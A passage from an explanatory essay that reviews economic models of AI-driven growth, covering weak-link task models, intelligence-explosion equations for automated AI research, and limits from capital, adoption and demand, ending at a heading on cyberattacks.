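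If machines can eventually do everything, the economy ends up where Nordhaus's does, with explosive growth and a capital share of 100%.

In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays close to 37%, yet growth still accelerates. Nordhaus and the Stanford tracker both treat a rising capital share as a sign of an approaching singularity, but that sign would be absent in this economy. The measure to watch would be how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks, which no official series records.

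Whether growth in this middle economy explodes or levels off depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output grows by 1%, the extra research and investment are enough to make income per person grow by Φ%. When Φ is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and growth per person settles at

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. When Φ is above one, each round is bigger and growth explodes. They put Φ at 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. With population growing by 1% a year, 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold, though the economy takes a very long time to get there.

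That 0.95 is uncomfortably close to one. The draft also has a short formula for calculating Φ from the automation rate, which gives 0.98 with the slow case's numbers and would mean long-run growth of 41%. The calculation of 0.95 also seems to contain an error. It uses a long-run capital share of 36%, but the draft's parameters give 41%, and with that share Φ is 1.13 and even the slow economy explodes. (An elasticity of 0.2, which Bayesian Investor, a blogger who follows this work, reports from a later draft, does give 36%.) None of this affects the next few decades much, but it means the slow case can't settle whether growth eventually explodes.

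Data on growth so far can't settle the question either, because in the slow case the three economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Theory gives some reason to expect full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a related model where machines improve by learning from data. In it, machines do every task in the limit, even when tasks are complementary, because they improve at the next task in line as fast as at the tasks they already do. But applying this result requires knowing whether data on tasks like caring for a confused patient at night in a dementia ward will accumulate as the model assumes.

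### The case that automation will be faster

Most critics accept that weak links exist but object to the assumption that the future rate of automation will resemble its past rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago.

Coey's best point is that companies would aim their research at the last weak links, because removing them would be very profitable. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, easy or hard. The order in which machines take over tasks, and the distances between them, are therefore fixed in advance, and the hardest task comes last. Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI, and that its research parameters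 come from a time before AI could help scientists search the literature or choose experiments.

His proposal to add digital workers, which firms could create by investing, is a smaller change than it sounds because the model already counts a machine that does a person's task as capital. Digital workers would change the result only if they spread to hard tasks faster than earlier machines did, and whether they would is the question at issue.

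Coey also raises the possibility that AI will help people with the weak links instead of replacing them. The model rules this out by assuming that better computers never make workers better at their own tasks. Relaxing that assumption would matter most in the economy where some tasks are never automated. Long-run growth there equals the rate at which workers' productivity grows, so if AI tools made nurses and electricians 3% more productive every year, growth would settle at 3% instead of 0.5%, which is still far from a singularity.

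Bayesian Investor makes a bolder forecast, of at least 30% annual growth by 2040. The blogger argues that the elasticity stops mattering once humans are no longer the weak links, so the date depends on when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around 2030, because AI now learns skills that carry over from one task to another and robots mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training. After that, other things such as energy would limit growth. The blogger also objects that the data used in the accounting end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. The objection is fair, and Jones and Tonetti's finding that the automation rate in software rose substantially over time suggests a change may already be under way.

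The two sides are far apart on the automation rate. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 79 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, or about 33 years at the fast case's 4%. Reaching 5% by 2030 would require a rate of 19% a year, more than ten times the historical average and more than four times the computer industry's rate. Nobody has measured a rate that high over a decade in any industry, though general-purpose AI has been available for less than a decade.

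Jones starts from the historical rate for several reasons. Over the past 150 years, electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet transformed the American economy, and many of them automated part of research, yet income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. In his May lecture he suggests that each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest such invention. He also gives examples of work that turned out to have more weak links than it seemed. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 race run by DARPA, an American defence agency. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans.

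These examples are better evidence that change is slow than they are for any particular rate. A task can go a long time without being automated and then be automated quickly, and both examples concern AI that people built for one job at a time. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes, with the truth probably a mixture, and don't claim that the slow case is the likely one. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

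The fast case assumes that AI will automate the economy no faster than computers automated their own industry, but automation could be faster than that if critics such as Bayesian Investor are right about robots. In theory, weak links don't guarantee a slow path either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

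In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that a late date should not be reassuring, because weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers. Breaking a single link can do an economy great harm, even though making it much richer requires strengthening nearly all of them. An AI system with superhuman skill at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab decades before growth reached 20% a year.

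## Allowing for AI that does research

Capital in Nordhaus's model improves by 10% a year whatever else happens. If AI systems do the research, the rate of improvement depends on their number and quality, which both depend on earlier improvements. This feedback can make a model reach infinity at a finite date. In recent models, that date falls between about a year and a half and nearly two decades after AI takes over research, but many reasonable parameter values produce no such date.

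### The loop between people and ideas

The oldest version of the loop ran through population. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how the economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993. Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Population then follows a hyperbola:

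N = C/(t* − t)

Here C is a constant and t* is the date when population becomes infinite. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted this curve to two thousand years of population estimates in 1960. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the fit dated the singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day.

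The curve fit the past well, but its predictions were wrong almost at once. It implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, which was about right. Starting from that year's population of 3 billion, it implies 7.5 billion people in 2000 and 29 billion in 2020. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and fewer than 8 billion in 2020. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The loop stopped working because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people to have ideas.

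In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a related equation, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. His median date for infinite output was 2047. The fit has the same weakness as von Foerster's, since most of its evidence comes from the centuries when higher output still led to population growth, and output in recent decades has grown more slowly than the equation predicts. The 2047 date is worth taking seriously only if something replaces population growth as the way higher output leads to more research. AI could, because a company with more money can run more AI researchers without waiting for the population to grow.

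### The equation for ideas

Charles Jones proposed the equation that most of this research uses in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and E the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce.

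With a fixed number of researchers, technological growth therefore slows toward zero. It stays constant only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. The long-run growth rate of technology is then λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A and the equation becomes

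growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Each improvement then enlarges the AI workforce by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. If r is below one, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

The date follows in two steps. Write g for the growth rate and ε for λ − β. When A grows by 1%, g grows by ε%, so g itself grows at the rate εg. This means that 1/g falls by ε every year. It starts at 1/g₀ and reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

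T = 1/(ε × g₀)

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Korinek and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so ε is 0.39, and assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

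The whole series of doublings takes 19 months. The formula gives the same answer, because a first doubling of 4.5 months means an initial growth rate of 13.5% a month, and 1/(0.39 × 0.135) is 19. By the time progress is ten times as fast, software is about 370 times as efficient and the date of infinite efficiency is two months away. Chan and colleagues treat that date as the point where the equation stops applying, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and chip speed is limited.

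The example is sensitive to its inputs. If β stays at 1.01 and r falls from 1.39 to 1.1, the 19 months become five and a half years. The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas theory normally sets the limit at twice as fast. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, the 19 months become about 26.

### Evidence on the strength of the loop

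The result depends on whether r is above one, and the data don't settle that. Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three branches of AI with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects other estimates, including one of 0.83 for computer chess.

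These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew very fast in the same years, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from the extra hardware. That would make r too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. They also measure how efficiently models can be trained, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run.

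The potential workforce is large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes AI systems that match experts and cost no more to run than today's, so it describes the workforce after full automation.

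AI companies are moving towards that point. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' working time for every human working day by mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figures measure activity and not r, and the same is true of Anthropic's. A company could automate all its research and still find that each improvement yielded less than the next one required.

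### Computing power for experiments

The equation includes only the number of researchers, but AI research also needs computing power to test ideas. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used, most of them will be waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on another elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort and computing power each account for half of the value of research inputs. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely many AI researchers would only double the pace of research on a fixed stock of chips. At zero, they would not speed it up at all. Above one, adding researchers could increase the pace without limit. Published estimates for AI research range from close to zero to above one.

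The disagreement is about how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose study Chan and colleagues summarise, found that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The largest runs then grow, and the experiments have to grow with them.

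Researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments by testing an idea on small models and extrapolating. This already works for some questions, such as how performance improves with more data, and AI researchers might get better at it. But some ideas help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little, so a laboratory that had tested it only on small models could have missed most of its value.

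### Efficiency and capability

The simple equation also lets quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any great researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption by applying the task model to AI research. It distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

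Improving efficiency alone can't cause an explosion, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do half of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, total research can't exceed about six times what the people could do by themselves, at the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because the same computing power gets spread over more tasks, so the number of AI researchers never grows. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines its speed.

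This splits r into two ratios:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both ratios have to exceed one. Efficiency has been growing by about 0.92 a year in logarithms, or 2.5-fold, and research staff at leading laboratories by 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, barely enough.

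The capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. The paper starts from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The paper attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power. It then assumes that AI can do every task up to that length and no longer ones, and uses the lengths of METR's 96 tasks to work out how much research work AI cannot yet do. On these assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remained, and the capability returns are 3.45.

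That figure is less safe than it looks because it depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, cuts it to about 1.3. Using the paper's most pessimistic distribution of task lengths cuts it to about 1.4. With both changes it falls to about 0.5. A task can also be hard for reasons other than length, such as having no clear measure of success.

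When the paper draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 draws. This isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published estimates and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The draws are more useful for showing that the result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

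An efficiency return of 1.07 also puts the singularity much further away than the 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example. If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and efficiency initially grows at 0.92 a year, ε is about 0.065 and the formula gives roughly 17 years. Two careful readings of much the same evidence therefore differ by a factor of ten in the time to a singularity, and with a slightly lower return there would be no singularity at all.

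### Time to build the next generation

Training an AI model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needs at least some fixed time to build the next, an infinite number of generations takes infinite time, however much each one improves on the last. Ord concludes that a singularity can occur at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero.

When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay before an improvement enlarges the AI workforce, the model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Software that was ten doublings ahead of today's would be twenty doublings ahead about half a year later. So although the delay rules out a singularity, it has much less effect on when growth passes a given threshold.

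Companies may also be able to shorten the delay by improving a model they have already trained, although nobody knows how far that can go.

The finite date also depends on the form of the equation. In Jones's equation with r above one, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so the doubling times shrink like 1, 0.76, 0.58 and add up to a finite total. Ord considers an equation in which every doubling adds the same amount to the growth rate, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and their sum grows without limit. Technology then outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. The two equations would be hard to tell apart over the first few doublings.

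Li and colleagues show that companies can delay the explosion, but not prevent it, by assigning a constant share of the AI workforce to something other than making AI more capable, such as safety research. With λ at 1.40, diverting half of the workforce multiplies the waiting time by 2.6, from 19 months to about 50. To prevent the explosion, the diverted share would have to keep rising, to about 47% when AI was ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as good.

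### How uncertain the date is, and when anyone would know

Discoveries arrive at irregular times, so even perfect knowledge of the loop would not give a single date. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more and more often as the software gets better. They keep Chan and colleagues' parameters and vary the size of each improvement. Randomness changes the date but not the condition for an explosion, which is still that r exceeds one.

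They also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The table shows the results, in months from the start of the loop.

| Each improvement makes software | Average date of explosion | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance within a year | Average time until an observer can tell | Average time left |
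|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost none | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% better | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the date is predictable and the warning comes early. If it depends on a few breakthroughs, the date could be anywhere from seven months to nearly five years away, and the average warning is about a week.

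Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes information that nobody has. It assumes that observers know when the loop began, the exact rate of progress at the start and how much each improvement would speed up the next. It also assumes that they see every improvement as it happens, whereas outsiders see only new products and published papers.

The forecast's proportional error stays the same as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles the software, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted to be 95% sure of finishing in time, would have to start while software still took at least 5.6 months to double. The recent doubling time is already about 4.5 months, so a fully automated loop that began today would leave too little time for that level of confidence.

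Uncertainty about r spreads the dates far more than luck does. Li and colleagues try a range for r from 0.73 to 2.09, which matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. This gives a 26% chance that no explosion happens. If one does, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The overall chance of an explosion within five years of full automation is therefore about 63%. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above one give extremely late dates, so an average date from such a model would be meaningless. A median needs to be reported with the probability that the explosion never happens.

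### From AI software to GDP

All of these dates are for software, and an explosion in software need not cause one in GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, even infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by less than half. Superhuman AI researchers would also have to wait for cells to grow, materials to arrive and regulators to approve their products.

For GDP to explode, the loop has to include the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps design better chips, for example, which then run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes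 if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the loops add up. The size of an AI workforce is the efficiency of its software times the quality of its chips times the number of chips. Suppose that the workforce grows by 1%, and follow what that makes possible in the next round:

- Software research is fully automated and has returns of 0.7, so software efficiency grows by 0.7%.
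- Chip research has returns of 4, but AI does only 5% of it, so chip quality grows by 0.2%.
- The extra output pays for 0.15% more chips.

The workforce then grows by 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.15, or 1.05%. Each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes, although growth from software research alone would have died out. A little automation outside software can therefore matter a lot, and near the threshold small changes can reverse the result. If AI did 3% of chip research instead of 5%, the total would be 0.97% and growth would not explode.

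Davidson and colleagues also run what they call a simple simulation, with parameters that follow recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in the other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, meaning that output and the AI workforce both become infinite.

The six years begin when the automation happens, so a calendar date needs a separate forecast. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's trend and find that AI could do research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. If all software research were automated by the end of that year, the simulated singularity would come by the end of 2034. Growth would pass Nordhaus's 20% before then, but perhaps not long before. If growth followed a simple hyperbola that started at 3% a year and reached infinity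 after six years, it would be 6% after three years and pass 20% after 5.1 years.

The six-year figure depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is that AI fully automates software research, including choosing which problems to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. The model also measures progress in AI by computational efficiency, so its AI workforce equals computing power times efficiency. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. The equation for ideas comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold when research effort multiplies every few months.

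The date also depends on ε, the amount by which feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In the formula for T, the wait is inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε turns six years into twelve. Published estimates of r for software alone range from below one to about four, so the evidence can't support a date as precise as six years, even if the mechanism is right.

Davidson and colleagues argue that weak links don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. In the task model of AI research, a ceiling limits what research can achieve, however many AI researchers there are. This ceiling is proportional to the human-only share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). At an elasticity σ of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The human-only share only has to shrink quickly enough that the ceiling rises faster than new ideas get harder to find, so AI never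 has to do the last task.

The "fast enough" condition is harder to meet outside AI laboratories, however. The figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* imply that better software alone shrinks the human-only share of AI research by almost 70% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in American private business as a whole has shrunk by 1.7% a year since 1950. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore much stronger for software than for GDP, unless AI also changes the pace of automation in the wider economy. Chan and colleagues add that no one has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

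### Automation that learns from data

Growth can also explode in a model without researchers. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia treat data as the source of progress. For example, when people at a company handle insurance claims, they produce records that train machines to handle more claims, which produces more records. Data from one task can also help machines do similar ones, so automation spreads.

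With a fixed stock of machines, this loop is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each further reduction takes longer than the last. If the share were inversely proportional to the square root of time, it would halve each time the number of years elapsed quadrupled. Progress can also be very uneven. A group of closely related tasks may automate quickly and produce data that mostly helps automate other tasks in the group, while automation stalls in the rest of the economy.

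If people can invest output in more machines, however, growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, each extra piece of data adds much less than the last, and machines wear out quickly. Data last for ever in the model, and more machines produce more data, which make all the machines more productive and let them do new tasks. Unlike Nordhaus's singularity, this one doesn't require an economy-wide elasticity above one along the way. Wages soar in Nordhaus's simulation, but here they eventually stagnate because people's work trains the machines that replace them.

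The paper doesn't fit the model to data or estimate a date. Its assumption that data never lose their value is generous, since records of how people did a job in 2026 may be of little use once the job has changed. But its model shows that the same learning process produces gradual automation when the number of machines is fixed and a singularity when the economy can keep building more of them.

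## Allowing for scarce capital, chips and power, and slow adoption

An AI system that can do a job adds nothing to output until somebody has built the chips to run it, supplied them with power and reorganised a firm to use it. Some of these requirements only delay a singularity. A two-year queue for grid connections, for example, might delay it by two years. Others limit the growth rate, and if the limit is below 20% a year, Nordhaus's singularity never happens, however capable the AI is.

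### From capability to GDP

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to work through these steps. The working paper turns assumptions about AI into paths for American GDP up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and has an interest in high expectations for it, but the paper gives its three scenarios no probabilities, and in one of them very little happens.

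The model is a task model like Jones and Tonetti's, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. A short formula gives the approximate gain in productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of people's work that AI can help with or take over, d is the share of those cases in which people use it, and a is the cost saving in each case, as a logarithm. The middle scenario assumes that AI can affect 30% of work by 2030, people use it in 40% of those cases, and a is 0.45, which means costs fall by 36%. Productivity then rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

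| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving in each case | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
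| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work. Cognitive jobs make up 62% of employment in the model, so AI does 48% of cognitive work. It could do 80% of cognitive work, but firms use it in only 60% of the cases where they could. Financial Express therefore overstates the scenario when it says AI takes over most knowledge-based tasks.

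If firms in the extreme scenario used the same AI in 20% of the possible cases instead of 60%, the formula's productivity gain would fall from 14% to 5%. Korinek told Michigan Public, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), that AI has no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". The public seems to expect people to use AI for less than it can do. In the paper's survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers implied that AI would be able to do 44% of all work by 2030, and that people would use it for 40% of what it could do.

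All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of work and people used it in about 10% of those cases. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so economic data up to now can't show which one the United States is in.

Growth in the extreme scenario stays below Nordhaus's threshold, and on these assumptions it couldn't stay at 15% for long. If AI eventually did all cognitive work at the cost savings assumed for 2030, GDP in the model would be about 2.3 times its level without AI. At 15% a year, the economy would make the rest of that gain in a little over four years. Further acceleration would need still better AI, robots for physical work or a strong research feedback loop. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and its research loop is so weak that the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues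 say the model can't produce a singularity, so its scenarios show how fast growth could rise in a few years without one.

### The capital it would take

More than half of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from additional capital. In the model, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, and the economy has three and a half years, from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, to add to it. Each extra 1% of capital therefore costs about 1% of GDP a year. The extreme scenario needs extra investment of 56% of GDP a year, on top of the usual 25% or so. The added capital totals roughly $66 trillion.

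Actual spending is far below the nearly 14% of GDP a year that the substantial scenario requires. Dambisa Moyo, in *AI引发的经济放缓阴影* ("The shadow of an AI-induced slowdown"), puts the American technology giants' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $650 billion, about 2% of GDP, which is close to what the modest scenario requires.

The $66 trillion is probably too high, because all capital in the model loses 5% of its value a year. Suppose AI replaces a worker who costs $100,000 a year, at a saving of 55%, so that the firm pays $45,000 a year for capital instead. At the model's rental rate of 11.5%, $45,000 rents $390,000 worth of machines. If the machines were chips that lost 25% of their value a year, the rental rate would be 31.5%, and $45,000 would rent only $143,000 worth. The initial investment would be much smaller, though the owner would have to replace the chips far more often.

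Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental rate. They admit that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. They also report what happens under other assumptions:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in the rental rate | GDP in 2030, substantial | GDP in 2030, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
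|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

All figures are relative to an economy without AI. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and workers lose out, because AI has taken over their tasks without making machines plentiful.

Even the first row is optimistic, because it requires extra investment of 34% of GDP a year. Without extra capital, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario shrinks to about 5%, even if every displaced worker finds a new job immediately. People would still do about 30% of the tasks that firms could automate, because the machines would be too expensive. Scarce capital therefore delays most of the gain until the economy has had time to save and build more capital.

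### Five assumptions that must hold together

Moll and Imas accept that even an undergraduate growth model can produce explosive growth. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things in practice: fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, buyers and investors for the output, no cyberattacks that destroy much of its value, and explosive technical progress from automated research. They expect at least one of these to fail. Their baseline of 4–5% growth is just below the 5.4% in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

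Requiring five conditions at once lowers the odds. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 50% each, that falls to about 3%. But the conditions aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate most jobs would probably also be good at research and at defending computers. If one condition failed, growth may also be slower but still exceed single digits. The argument is therefore stronger as a list of things to check than as a calculation of probability.

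Fast automation is the most doubtful of the four conditions that concern the economy outside research. AEI notes that electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power in America, and automatic exchanges nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Anthropic's scenarios assume much faster adoption. If AI use keeps following their S-shaped curves, it rises from 10% to 90% of possible cases in about 19 years in the modest scenario, nine in the substantial one and six in the extreme one.

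Software spreads faster than electric motors did because firms don't have to rebuild their factories to use it, though they may still have to redesign how they work. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects privacy rules and the need to overhaul processes to hold back the gains from AI at banks, hospitals, drug companies and manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take...*. These obstacles delay the gains but don't limit their eventual size.

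Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) gives a good example from his 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity. Quiggin's copy took six weeks to arrive by sea from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

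#### Spending on what AI automates

The Baumol effect would slow growth if spending shifted away from the goods that AI makes plentiful. If output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and output of everything else by 2%, total output grows by 10% when automated goods make up 29% of spending, and by 20% only when they make up 64%.

Imas expects spending to shift to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value is that a person was involved. In an interview with Imas and Trammell, *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether people's services for one another could be a large part of an economy in which machines also build factories and do research. The argument from consumer tastes doesn't settle this, because GDP also includes investment. Even if households spent nearly everything on live ballet and human teachers, companies could keep buying machines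 to make more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu are dismissive of the argument from tastes, which they think often underestimates AI that could do the full range of human work. But people may prefer human work even when AI does it equally well. An audience might want to watch human dancers even if a robot could dance perfectly. How much this preference limits growth depends on what share of their income people would spend on human work if they were several times richer, which is unknown.

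#### Buyers and investors

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation would ruin a mass-market economy because wage earners are the ones who buy the products. Anthropic's extreme scenario seems to create exactly this problem, because total wages in 2030 are almost the same as they would be without AI and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

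But if the owners spend their income on consumption or new machines, the output can still be sold. If they do neither, demand falls short. That could cause a severe recession, especially with unemployment near 12%, but governments have ways to restore demand. Korinek and colleagues leave this danger out, since job losses in their model don't reduce spending. They calculate that a transfer of 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off.

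If people don't want much more than they already have, weak demand would cap growth rather than just delay it. Growth of 20% a year would require demand for about six times as much output after ten years. The economist Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* that people in rich countries may be nearing the point where they have enough, so even a godlike AI could create only limited value for them. He offers this as a guess that needs more thought.

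Investors could also lose patience before the gains arrive. Moyo notes that technology companies used to pay for AI infrastructure mostly out of their own funds, but increasingly borrow or issue shares. The International Monetary Fund's baseline forecast assumes the AI boom will fade over time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026). The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, warned that demand would fall if investors revised their view of AI's profits. A crash would cut the supply of capital just as the economy needed more of it, and could delay the gains by years. Investment could resume later, because the technology would be no less capable.

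#### Cyberattacks

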